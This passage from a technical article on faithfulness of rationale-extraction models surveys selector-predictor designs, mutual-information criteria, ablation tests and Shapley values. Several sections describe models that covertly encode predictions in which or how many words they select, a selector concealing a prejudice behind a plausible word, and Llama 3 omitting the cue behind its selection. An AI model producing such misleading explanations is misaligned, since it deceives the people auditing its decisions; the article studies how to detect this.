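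This training rewards both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The paper proves that a selection meeting its conditions for sufficiency, comprehensiveness and compactness minimises the training objective, although training may not reach that minimum. The complement predictor is a separate network trained to predict from the unselected input, whereas the ERASER comprehensiveness score runs the original predictor on that input. The unselected input could therefore contain information that the complement predictor uses but the original predictor would not.

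### Training the two parts separately

In FRESH, Jain and colleagues (2020) train the selector and the classifier separately instead of jointly. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the words in each text, for instance by attention or gradients. They then keep the highest-scoring words and train a new classifier on these excerpts alone. This avoids the noise of REINFORCE, and the selector and classifier no longer have to adapt to each other while both are changing.

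The second classifier learns to predict from the excerpts, so its training rewards sufficiency. But its errors are not used to train the selection step, and nothing rewards comprehensiveness. The excerpts can be useful even if the scores are not faithful to the first classifier, because the second classifier makes the final prediction.

### Mutual information and correlated features

Researchers usually describe the joint training objective as maximising the *mutual information* between the rationale $R$ and the label $Y$:

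$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the rationale, and $H(Y \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains with it. The data fix $H(Y)$, so the selector can only reduce $H(Y \mid R)$. In practice, it minimises the predictor's cross-entropy, a loss that is high when the true label gets a low probability. This criterion is a form of sufficiency because it measures how well the rationale alone predicts the label.

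A feature can carry information about a label without having influenced it. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, give an example in which half the beers come from good brands and half from bad ones. Appearance and taste each match the quality of the brand with probability 0.9. The label concerns only appearance and matches it with probability 0.9. If the taste is good, the appearance is good with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the label is positive with probability 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756. A selector can therefore reduce the loss by picking comments about taste.

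Comments about appearance would reduce the prediction error more than comments about taste, so a perfect search would choose them. But a selector that starts with irrelevant words improves by moving towards either kind of comment, and it can get stuck on taste. In one review that Liu and colleagues show, the standard design selected a description of the taste to explain a label for appearance.

A predictor that sees only comments about taste relies on them, so those comments could be a faithful rationale and still be an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues want to explain how the texts relate to their labels, not how one model behaves. They evaluate rationales by their overlap with human annotations, which measures plausibility.

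### Replacing the criterion

Their alternative, *maximum remaining discrepancy*, ignores what the rationale says about the label and looks at what happens without it. The selector maximises

$$D_{KL}\left(P(Y \mid X)\ \Vert\ P(Y \mid X \setminus R)\right)$$

which measures how much the label's probabilities change when the rationale is missing from the full text $X$. Removing comments about taste changes nothing as long as the comments about appearance remain, because taste adds no information once the appearance is known. For the beer example, the two criteria give these values in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss:

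| Selected comments | Mutual information with the label | Average change when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.20 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.53 | 0.33 |

The new criterion treats text about taste like noise, so it rewards the model only for moving its selection towards text about appearance. It rewards comprehensiveness but not sufficiency, and the predictor trains on full texts and complements (the text left after removing the rationale), never on the rationale itself. With about 10% of the text selected, the rationales for palate matched human annotations with an F1 score of 63.5, compared with 52.4 for the standard design and 53.1 for the best of the other methods. For most other aspects and rationale lengths, the lead over the best competitor was a few points or less.

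In *Breaking Free from MMI*, the same research group (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found another weakness in mutual information. They point out that either half of "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much" is enough to predict a positive label, so a selector that has found one half gains little by adding the other. They also gave a trained predictor mixtures of human-marked words and random words from the same review. Once more than about 60% of the words were human-marked, adding more of them reduced the loss more slowly.

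They therefore trained the selector to maximise the length of the vector that represents the rationale inside the predictor. They reasoned that a network responds strongly to features it has learned to use and weakly to unfamiliar ones. The rationales' overlap with the annotations for beer appearance rose from 66.5 to 72.7, and to 75.2 when they combined the new reward with the old one. The new reward alone targets neither sufficiency nor comprehensiveness, although the predictor still learns to predict from the rationale. A strong internal response also may not favour the predicted class, so an ablation test is still needed.

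Mutual information can mislead even when the original data contain no misleading correlations, because selection can create them. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual criterion but adds an attacker, a network that searches each text for words that make the predictor choose the wrong label. The predictor then learns to give both labels equal probability when it sees those words. With about 10% of the text selected, this raised the overlap for beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8. The selector is still rewarded for sufficiency, but it gains less from patterns that the attacker can use to mislead the predictor.

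### One model for both tasks

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, combined the selector, predictor and complement predictor in one network. The network reads the full text once and outputs a prediction and a separate mask for each class. Separate masks are useful when a text belongs to several classes, because each class can have its own rationale.

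The classifier trains on full texts in the usual way. To train the masks, Brinner and Zarrieß create two altered copies of each text for its correct class. One copy blends the words outside the rationale towards meaningless padding, and the other does the same to the rationale. The loss rewards a correct prediction from the first copy and a low probability for the correct class from the second. This loss updates only the masks, so the rationale has to fit a classifier that does not adapt to the altered copies.

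This loss rewards both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Brinner and Zarrieß compared their model with their own versions of the older designs on film reviews and on research abstracts about invasive species. They averaged the two ablation scores over 19 rationale lengths, using the probability of the correct class instead of the predicted one:

| Model | Film reviews: sufficiency (lower is better) | Film reviews: comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Abstracts: sufficiency | Abstracts: comprehensiveness |
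|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selector and predictor | −0.024 | 0.210 | −0.052 | 0.367 |
| With complement predictor | 0.003 | 0.354 | 0.017 | 0.472 |
| Single model | −0.029 | 0.851 | 0.088 | 0.697 |

Adding the complement predictor raised comprehensiveness on both datasets and made sufficiency slightly worse, as expected from the change in the loss. The single model had by far the highest comprehensiveness, but its sufficiency on the abstracts was the worst of the three. These scores come from different classifiers, so Edin and colleagues' objection to comparing raw scores across models applies. The single model was also trained on something close to the tests, which could explain part of its lead.

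On the abstracts, this design had a classification F1 score of 0.777, about the same as an ordinary classifier's 0.776. The selector-predictor model reached 0.753 and the three-player model 0.703. But the design drops the restriction that Lei and colleagues started from. Its classifier reads every word, so words outside the rationale can influence the prediction directly.

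## Does showing the predictor only the rationale make it faithful?

A select-then-predict model seems to guarantee faithfulness by design. The predictor receives only the selected words, so unselected words can't enter its computation. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues call this property "certification of exclusion". DeYoung and colleagues relied on it when they exempted such models from ERASER's ablation tests.

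But the selector reads the whole text, so an unselected word can change which words it picks, and the predictor can respond to that choice. If the choice itself signals the class to the predictor, regardless of what the selected words mean, the rationale is *encoding* the prediction. The rationale is then a poor explanation of why the model made its prediction, even though it is the predictor's only input.

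### A classification hidden in the word count

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, describe a hypothetical model of this kind. It starts with an ordinary sentiment classifier that reads the full text. A selector then passes on the first word if the classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative. A predictor receives only these words and learns to reproduce the classifier's output, which it can do from the number of words alone.

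For the film review that begins "The first act drags", a positive classification would produce the rationale "The", and a negative one would produce "The first". The complete model would be as accurate as the hidden classifier, because the predictor would only have to recover that classifier's label from the rationale.

A reader would be suspicious of "The" as a rationale, so Zheng and colleagues also describe a disguised version. Its selector passes on the three most positive words after a positive classification and the three most negative words after a negative one. These rationales would look excellent even if the hidden classifier had relied on the name "Spielberg". A single network can learn to imitate the classifier and the selection rule together, so the model doesn't need visibly separate parts and can look like any other selector from the outside.

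Adding a complement predictor, which penalises the selector for leaving out useful words, would not solve the problem. The selector could include all the useful words along with its one- or two-word cue, and the predictor could ignore everything except the cue. The longer rationale would also make the cue harder to notice.

### Trojan explanations and dominant selectors

The example proves that the design permits encoding, but not that trained models do it. Jacovi and Goldberg looked for signs of it in real models. They call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its readers would not expect. The information could be in the position or number of the selected words, or in an arbitrary code, such as commas for one class and full stops for another. The selector could also leave out everything typical of the other classes, so that the predictor predicts a default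 class.

They trained a separate network to predict each model's decisions from the mask alone, without any of the words. It did better than guessing for all three designs they tested:

| Selection method | Film-review sentences (2 classes) | News articles (4 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Sampled mask with REINFORCE | 59.7% | 41.4% |
| Continuous mask | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| FRESH (parts trained separately) | 52.2% | 35.4% |

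Another test used only the length of the selected text and its counts of capital letters and certain punctuation marks. On longer film reviews, these predicted the REINFORCE model's decisions 57.8% of the time, compared with 51.2% for the same counts taken from the full text.

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this does not prove the predictors used such signals. The pattern could have another cause. For example, if reviewers tend to complain at greater length than they praise, a selector that only marked the relevant text would also produce masks that differ between the classes.

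A *dominant selector* is harder to spot because the selected words do support the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In this example, "Iran" is a stronger sign of a negative review in the training data than "disappointed", which also appears in phrases like "not disappointed". The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but it passes "disappointed" to the predictor because it has learned to imitate human rationales, and people avoid giving a country as their reason.

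The predictor can safely treat "disappointed" as negative, because the selector passes it on only after classifying the review as negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would make the prediction positive. A developer who saw the rationale would think the model had given too much weight to a reasonable word, and would miss its prejudice against Iran.

### How a code can arise in training

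Ordinary joint training can reward a code, so nobody has to design one. The selector and predictor get a low loss by predicting accurately from few features, and a code needs very few. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) consider the case where the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes. They prove that if the training objective penalises longer selections, its best solution never selects more than one feature. The selector can assign a different feature to each class and select the one assigned to the correct class.

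They demonstrated the problem with L2X, a method that trains a selector and predictor together, on images of handwritten digits. When L2X could select only one of the 784 pixels in each image, its predictor still identified 96.0% of the digits, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw whole images. One pixel can't show the shape of a digit, so the predictor must have been using the pixel's position as a code for one of the ten digits.

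A code can also start by accident, because a selector can create a misleading correlation in data that contained none, as Liu and colleagues show. For example, full stops are equally common in good and bad beer reviews, but if the selector happens to pick them more often from good reviews, a full stop becomes a sign of a good review *among the selected words*. The predictor learns this sign, and its lower loss then rewards the selector for picking more full stops. For a pattern $T$, label $Y$ and selector $g$, $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$ can hold in the data while $P(Y \mid T, g)$ differs from $P(Y)$. In one review, which they admit is cherry-picked, the model correctly rated a beer's appearance as positive, and its entire rationale was a single full stop.

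They also trained a selector to pick about 10% of each review's text with no reward for accuracy. A predictor trained on these more or less random fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58% on the same fragments, where guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns. The first predictor's weak performance on new reviews supports this conclusion. The 58% is weaker evidence, because a predictor trained on full texts might miss real clues in such fragments.

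### Feeding the selection back into the model

In *Can I Trust the Explainer?*, Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2019) proposed a simple check for encoding, which they call a *handshake* between the two components. In their example, a model selects "very" from "very good" and predicts a score of 1. It selects "not" from "not good" and predicts 0.1. If "good" appears without either word, it selects "good" and predicts 0.8. Otherwise, it selects nothing and predicts 0.5. The word "good" matters to the first two predictions but is missing from their rationales.

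The check runs the model again with the rationale as its whole input. If $S(x)$ is the selection from text $x$, the text passes when

$$S(S(x)) = S(x)$$

The example model selects nothing and predicts 0.5 when given only "very", so the check detects the handshake. Camburu and colleagues applied this check to the model of Lei and colleagues, trained separately for three aspects of the beer reviews. The selection changed on the second pass in 15.9% of reviews for appearance, 72.0% for aroma and 39.2% for palate.

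These figures don't show how often the models encoded. Training penalised scattered selections, so the selector may have included an article such as "the" at the edge of a useful phrase. If it drops "the" on the second pass, the review fails the check even though the predicted rating may hardly change. Camburu and colleagues therefore called the failures *potential* handshakes. They couldn't easily separate the harmless cases, so they discarded every review that failed. The selector was also trained on complete reviews, so it might behave erratically when given a few disconnected words.

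They wanted the remaining reviews for testing post-hoc explanation methods. If a review passed, they assumed that its unselected words had contributed nothing to the prediction. They then looked for selected words that were clearly relevant, meaning that removing one from the selection changed the rating by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation method made an error if it ranked an unselected word above a clearly relevant one. They tested LIME, L2X and SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of the other words. The table gives the share of reviews in which each method's top-ranked word was an unselected one:

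| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| SHAP | 4.7% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| L2X | 6.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% |

The rate of any ranking error ranged from 9.2% for SHAP on palate to 32.1% for LIME on aroma. In one palate review, the model selected only the word "gorgeous", but LIME and SHAP both ranked "mouthfeel" and "lacing" in the top two places. This is a mistake only if those two words had no influence on the prediction, so the results depend on whether passing the check rules out a handshake.

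### Why a pass does not rule out encoding

Camburu and colleagues offer a proof that showing the predictor only the rationale makes the rationale faithful. They reason that if a single unselected word influences the prediction through a handshake, removing it should change the prediction, so a word whose removal changes nothing was not part of a handshake. They conclude that if removing all the unselected words at once leaves the prediction unchanged, none of them was part of a handshake. A review that passes the check meets this condition, because the same selection always leads to the same prediction.

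Let $f$ be the whole model and $N$ the set of unselected words. The argument about single words requires $f(x \setminus \{w\}) = f(x)$ for every word $w$ in $N$. The check shows only that $f(x \setminus N) = f(x)$, which does not imply that removing a single unselected word leaves the prediction unchanged.

The word-counting model of Zheng and colleagues is a counterexample. Suppose its hidden classifier calls the film review positive, but would call it negative without the word "superb". The selector passes on one word, "The", and the prediction is positive. If "superb" is deleted, the selector passes on two words, "The first", and the prediction becomes negative. By the proof's own standard, "superb" therefore contributed to the original prediction, even though the predictor never saw it.

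If we feed "The" back into the model, the selector has only that word to pass on, whatever the hidden classifier outputs. The selection stays the same, the predictor counts one word, and the review passes the test. Every positive prediction would pass, even though the unselected words determined all of them. An empty selection would also pass automatically, so a selector could signal one class by sending nothing.

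Negative predictions might not pass. When the model receives only "The first", its hidden classifier must label two words that contain no information about the film. If it labels them negative, the selector returns both words and the review passes. If it labels them positive, the selector returns only "The" and the review fails. Whether the check catches this code or misses it entirely therefore depends on how the classifier labels meaningless text.

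Requiring a clearly relevant word would not help either, because both words in "The first" would count as clearly relevant. Removing either one leaves a single word, which the predictor classifies as positive.

The check can still catch some codes, such as "very" for "very good". But the errors attributed to LIME, SHAP and L2X are less certain than Camburu and colleagues suggest. "Mouthfeel" may have influenced the selector's choice of "gorgeous", although their results don't show that it did.

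### A judge that never learned the code

Another approach is to give the rationale to a different predictor. If that predictor trains on the selector's own choices, however, it can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues avoid this with EVAL-X, a separate judge that trains on randomly masked inputs. Each feature has a 50% chance of being visible, whatever the input contains. Training maximises

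$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{r}\left[\log q(y \mid m(x,r))\right]$$

where $r$ is the random mask, $m(x,r)$ is the input with the hidden features replaced by a mask token, and $q$ is the probability the judge gives to the true label. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the judge can only learn what the visible features themselves indicate. It then receives the selector's choices. A large gap between its accuracy and that of the original predictor suggests encoding. If it received only the word "The" from a film review, for instance, it would have little to go on.

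On the digits, L2X's accuracy fell from 96.0% with its own predictor to 11.4% with EVAL-X, about the same as guessing. The accuracy of INVASE, another method that trains both parts together, fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. On chest X-rays that showed either a normal or an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0%, again close to guessing.

Jethani and colleagues also trained the predictor in their own selection method, REAL-X, with random masks so that it could not adapt to the selector. Its accuracy on the digits fell only from 93.8% to 86.7%. Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays, and REAL-X ranked 1.08 on average, compared with 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists judged whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis, so their rankings are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

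A low EVAL-X score can also mean that the judge is poor at handling the kind of selection it receives. A random mask leaves about half of the 784 pixels visible, so the judge's training would almost never have included a lone visible pixel. This hardly matters for the L2X result, because no judge could recognise digits from one pixel, but it makes smaller gaps harder to interpret. Developers can also train a selector to score well on EVAL-X. Even a good score shows only that the selected features predict the label, because EVAL-X doesn't measure how the original predictor used them.

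### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in terms of probability. Let $v$ be a set of features, $a$ the values they have in the input, and $E_v$ a variable that equals 1 if the selector picks exactly that set. The selection is encoding if, for some selections that actually occur, the label $y$ still depends on $E_v$ once the values are known:

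$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v = a$$

Without encoding, knowing which features the selector chose gives no information about the label beyond what the features' values already give. The word-counting model fails this condition. Starting with "The" is almost no evidence of a review's sentiment, but when the selector passes on only "The", the prediction is positive.

The definition also covers selections that look sensible. Puli and colleagues use an example with three features, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label matches $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. A selector that picks $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second leaves out $c$, even though $c$ determines its choice. When $a$ is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. If we also know that the selector picked $a$, the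 probability is 0.9, because $c$ must be 1.

Jethani and colleagues give a medical example. If a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A rationale that contains only the scan leaves out the blood test that made the scan relevant.

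Removing the rationale does not reveal this omission. In the three-feature example, the two features left after removal say nothing about the label, so even a predictor trained on them can only guess. By that standard the rationale looks perfect. EVAL-X does better, but only up to a point. These are the average log-probabilities that an ideal judge would give the true label:

| Selected features | EVAL-X score (higher is better) | Encoding? |
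|---|---|---|
| $c$ and whichever of $a$ or $b$ matters | −0.33 | No |
| Whichever of $a$ or $b$ matters | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always $a$ | −0.61 | No |
| Always $c$ | −0.69 | No |

Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score is never encoding. But if the selector may pick only one feature, the selection in the first row is not allowed, and the encoding selection gets the best score. Limits on length are common because people want short rationales.

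Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

$$\text{STRIPE-X} = \text{EVAL-X} - \alpha\, I(E_v; y \mid x_v)$$

The last term is the average amount of information about the label that the choice of features provides beyond what their values provide. In the example it is about 0.10, so with the weight of $\alpha = 20$ they used in their experiments, the encoding selection's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.5. A selection without encoding has no penalty and, with two equally common classes, scores at least −0.69. A score below that therefore indicates encoding, provided the models used to estimate the two terms are accurate.

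REAL-X can also produce unfaithful rationales. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour determined whether the upper or lower animal picture set the label. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always picked the animal that set the label and never the colour. Training the predictor separately had kept the predictor from learning a code, but the selector could still use a feature that it left out of the rationale.

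They found the same omission when they asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and select the important words. Each review described a day with one adjective and a film with another, then ended with either "that is it" or an instruction to reverse the adjectives. When the day was "resplendent" and the film "hollow", Llama 3 selected "hollow" with the first ending and "resplendent" with the second. They had instructed it to include every word on which it based its selection, but in more than 70% of cases it selected the right adjective and left out the ending. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78.

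### Whether people can follow the selector

Zheng and colleagues argue that a rationale explains little unless people understand how the selector chose it. To see how predictable selectors are, they replaced single nouns, verbs and adjectives in film-review sentences with near-synonyms, such as "author" for "writer". They used a language model to propose words that fitted the sentence, and a dictionary of synonyms to filter out those with a different meaning. Human judges checked 100 replacements and found that 91 kept the sentiment, and that the original rationale was still adequate for all 91.

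When replacing a word left the prediction unchanged, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the continuous-mask model of Bastings and colleagues and in 22.6% for the REINFORCE model of Lei and colleagues. Usually the rationale gained or lost only one word. For the REINFORCE model, 78.3% of the changes were at the replaced word. For the more accurate continuous-mask model, over 70% were at other words, often five or more positions away.

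Graduate students who knew machine learning then studied ten of a model's real selections and tried to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40. Neither result demonstrates encoding, because a selector might switch between equally good words. But the students could not predict the selections, so they could not have noticed a code in them.

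Jacovi and Goldberg suggest a different order, *predict-select-verify*, in which the predictor first classifies the full text. A selector then looks for words that are enough on their own for the same predictor to assign the same class. The selector can't determine the class through its choice of words, because the predictor has already assigned it. Zheng and colleagues object that the predictor has to process texts with most words masked, and that its output on these may be arbitrary. Jacovi and Goldberg try to reduce this risk by also training the predictor on randomly masked texts.

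Even then, the design guarantees only that the selected words are sufficient for the prediction. If the predictor classified the film about Iran as negative because of the country, the selector could still choose "disappointed" as the rationale, and it would pass verification as long as that word alone also produced a negative prediction.

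## If removing the rationale changes nothing, was it unused?

A model can rely on a word even though deleting that word barely changes the prediction. Camburu, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2020), in *The Struggles and Subjectivity of Feature-Based Explanations*, show this with an invented sentiment model that scores reviews from −1 to 1, where 0 is neutral. It applies the first of these rules that fits:

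- If the text contains "very good", return 0.9.
- If it contains "nice", return 0.7.
- If it contains "good", return 0.6.
- Otherwise, return 0.

For "The movie was good, it was actually nice", the model returns 0.7 because of "nice" and never reaches the rule for "good". If "nice" is deleted, the model reaches that rule and returns 0.6, so the comprehensiveness of "nice" is only 0.1, although "nice" alone determined the original output. Deleting only "good" changes nothing, and deleting both words lowers the score to 0.

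Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, connects this problem to a puzzle from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle still breaks without one of the rocks, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds that neither broke the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if she had missed. Philosophers call this *preemption*, and "good" is in the position of Billy's rock. Mueller mainly discusses components inside a network, where researchers have found backups that take over when another component fails, but the reasoning also applies to words.

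### Redundancy, interaction and cancellation

Three invented classifiers show how a pair of words can mislead a tester. The table gives the probability each classifier assigns to "positive" when the tester deletes one, both or neither of the words from an otherwise unchanged review.

| Words left in the review | Redundancy ("moving", "superb") | Interaction ("must", "see") | Cancellation ("superb", "drags") |
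|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| First only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Second only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

With redundancy, either word is enough, so deleting one has no effect and deleting both lowers the probability by 0.40. With interaction, the classifier needs both words, so deleting either one lowers the probability by the full 0.40. Each word then looks decisive alone, and adding the two drops would double the real effect. With cancellation, deleting "superb" lowers the probability by 0.34 and deleting "drags" raises it by 0.15, but deleting both changes nothing. Testing only single-word deletions will therefore miss the redundant pair, and testing only whole-pair deletions will miss the cancelling pair.

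Single words often have only small effects. In 58% to 73% of the beer reviews that passed Camburu and colleagues' handshake check, no single selected word changed the rating by as much as 0.1.

Words can also look redundant because of how a classifier turns scores into probabilities. Suppose "moving" and "superb" each add 3 to the gap between the two class scores, and nothing else in the review matters. The probability is 0.998 with both words, 0.953 with one and 0.5 with neither. Deleting the first word lowers the probability by 0.045, and deleting the second lowers it by about ten times as much, even though the two words have equal weight. Measuring the gap itself shows a fall of 3 each time. Mueller thinks that causes of the same effect in a network often add up like this and are not truly interchangeable. If so, removing any one of them would have a small measurable effect.

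### Sufficient and necessary words

A set of words is *sufficient* if the model gives the same or almost the same output when it sees only those words. A *minimal sufficient subset* is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if it loses any of its words. For the review above, "nice" is the only minimal sufficient subset. If the tester accepts any score of at least 0.6 as the same decision, "good" becomes a second one.

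Researchers use *necessary* in a weaker and a stronger sense. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a feature is necessary if changing it alone can change the prediction. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) uses the stronger sense, in which removing the necessary features must lower the output to about the level the model gives with no information about the input. "Nice" is necessary in the weaker sense because deleting it changes the score, but not in the stronger sense, because the remaining score of 0.6 is still far from 0. Only "nice" and "good" together meet the stronger standard.

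These definitions help explain why so many single deletions have no effect. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes the result that every minimal sufficient subset shares at least one feature with every set of features that could change the prediction. So changing a single feature can change the prediction only if that feature belongs to *every* minimal sufficient subset. Otherwise, some sufficient subset remains intact and guarantees the prediction. In this theory, a sufficient subset must guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, which is stricter than preserving the prediction when they are deleted.

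### What Shapley values measure

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. Applied to a text, they divide the model's output among the words. SHAP, one of the methods in the beer-review test, estimates them. For a text $x$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

$$w_i = \sum_{S \subseteq x \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[m(S \cup \{i\}) - m(S)\right]$$

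where $S$ is a set of other words and $m(S)$ is the output when the model sees only those words. This is the same as adding the words to an empty text in every possible order and averaging how much the output rises when word $i$ arrives. In the example, only "nice" and "good" ever change the output, so only their relative order matters:

| Order of arrival | Rise from "nice" | Rise from "good" |
|---|---|---|
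| "nice", then "good" | 0.7 | 0 |
| "good", then "nice" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The Shapley values add up to the score of 0.7. The value for "good" is almost as high as the value for "nice", but the minimal sufficient subset leaves "good" out. Both explanations are correct. A Shapley value describes a word's average effect across many reduced versions of the review, while the minimal sufficient subset shows which words are enough to produce the original score.

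The difference is larger for "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", which scores 0.9. The minimal sufficient subset is "very" and "good", but the Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" gets about three times as much credit as "very" because "very" only helps when "good" is present, even though the model never reached the rule for "nice". In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) treats the choice between the two kinds of explanation as subjective. A test built around one kind can therefore penalise a method that correctly gives the other. This is another reason to be cautious about SHAP's error rates on the beer reviews, since that test was designed for methods that select a subset.

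Shapley values also don't distinguish redundancy from interaction. In the first table of this section, each redundant word and each interacting word has a value of 0.20. Minimal sufficient subsets separate these cases, because the redundant words form two subsets of one word each and the interacting words form a single subset of two. But minimal sufficient subsets leave out the cancelling words "superb" and "drags", which have Shapley values of about +0.25 and −0.25.

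Camburu and colleagues therefore suggest using both. In one of their examples, a model adds up its scores for a beer with "an amazing appearance, a good smell, a bad taste". The smell and taste scores cancel out, so "amazing" and "appearance" are sufficient for the total of 1. The Shapley values show that "good" (0.40) and "bad" (−0.23) also contribute. But "smell" gets 0.15 and "taste" only 0.03, although the model counts all three aspects equally, so even the combination describes this simple model imperfectly.

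Researchers also disagree about how much credit duplicates deserve. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) duplicates each AI agent in a team and removes one agent at a time. The removals show no effect because an agent's copy can do the same work. The paper treats this as a failure of the removal method. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) instead recommends shifting credit from duplicated passages to ones that add something unique. Giving duplicates credit makes sense for judging what each part can do, while reducing their credit makes sense for judging what would be lost without each part.

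### Reading the two scores together

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can narrow down what a null result means. The interpretations below assume that deleting words has no effect other than removing information.

| | Low sufficiency score (the rationale alone keeps the prediction) | High sufficiency score (the rationale alone loses it) |
|---|---|---|
| **High comprehensiveness** | The rationale provides most of the support, and the complement has no full substitute. | The model needs the rationale together with other words, or the rationale is only part of the evidence. |
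| **Low comprehensiveness** | The complement also contains enough evidence, or the model predicts this class by default. | The model did not use the rationale, its words cancel out, or they need other words and also have substitutes. |

Redundancy lowers comprehensiveness only when the substitute is outside the rationale. If "moving" and "superb" are both in the rationale, ablating it removes both words, and the probability falls. In that case, you can't tell from the scores that one of the words would have been enough.

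A feature that contains no evidence can score high on both measures. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* points out that removing the question from a language model's input disrupts the answer no matter where the evidence is. The question would therefore score high on comprehensiveness, but the model couldn't answer from the question alone if the facts were in the other passages.

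A rationale can belong to a minimal sufficient subset and still have low comprehensiveness and a high sufficiency score, the combination that seems to show most clearly that the model ignored it. Camburu and colleagues give the example of a model that rates only the taste of a beer and gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. That score requires "Tastes" plus either of the other two words, so "Tastes" and "good" form a minimal sufficient subset. Yet removing "good" changes nothing because "refreshing" remains, and "good" alone scores 0 because nothing connects it to taste.

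Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026), in *Jevidence*, sorted 3,279 questions in a similar way. The classifiers they studied were built from current language models and give a probability for each possible answer without writing any text. Human annotators had marked the evidence for each answer in a document. The researchers deleted each passage separately, then all the marked passages together, and finally everything except the marked passages. They also trained a small model to predict the effect of each single deletion using the classifier's attention, and compared its rankings with those from the actual deletions.

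In one group of questions, deleting at least one marked passage lowered the answer's probability by 0.05 or more. Here, the passage with the largest deletion effect was a human-marked one almost as often as the attention method's top choice, with gaps of 1.2 and 4.6 percentage points for two classifiers. In the other three groups, single deletions were 20 to 30 points behind for one classifier and 34 to 42 points behind for the other. These groups contained questions where:

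- only deleting all the marked passages together had an effect;
- the unmarked text also contained enough evidence;
- the classifier did not need the document.

Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so not every gap is evidence against single deletions. If a classifier can answer without the document, a deletion effect near zero is correct, and the attention method is finding passages the classifier may not need. The questions where only the joint deletion had an effect are better evidence that single deletions miss some of what the classifier relies on, because on those questions it did depend on the marked passages as a group.

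### Looking for substitutes

The remedy that takes the least computation is to compare the model's output on the complement with its output on an empty input. The tester already has the first output from the comprehensiveness test, so this takes only one extra run of the model. For the rationale "nice", the complement scores 0.6 and an empty text scores 0, so the complement must contain other evidence. The comparison does not show which words substitute for the rationale. Mueller also recommends the reverse of ablation, which is to switch on an inactive component. For words, this would mean adding "good" to a neutral review, which would raise the score from 0 to 0.6.

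Another remedy is to remove words in groups. A text of 100 words has about $10^{30}$ subsets, so testers have to sample. ContextCite, one of the methods Cheng and colleagues tested, deletes random groups of passages and fits a weighted sum to the results. With 128 runs per question, its top-ranked passage was a human-marked one 86.4% of the time for one classifier and 79.2% for another, compared with 78.4% and 62.9% for single deletions, but it took about twice as long.

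Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search for several separate sufficient subsets. The tester first sets a threshold that the output has to reach. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Mask the word whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until every word is masked.
2. Restore the words in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words are the first subset.
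3. Mask that subset and search the remaining words in the same way.
4. Stop when the remaining words no longer reach the threshold.

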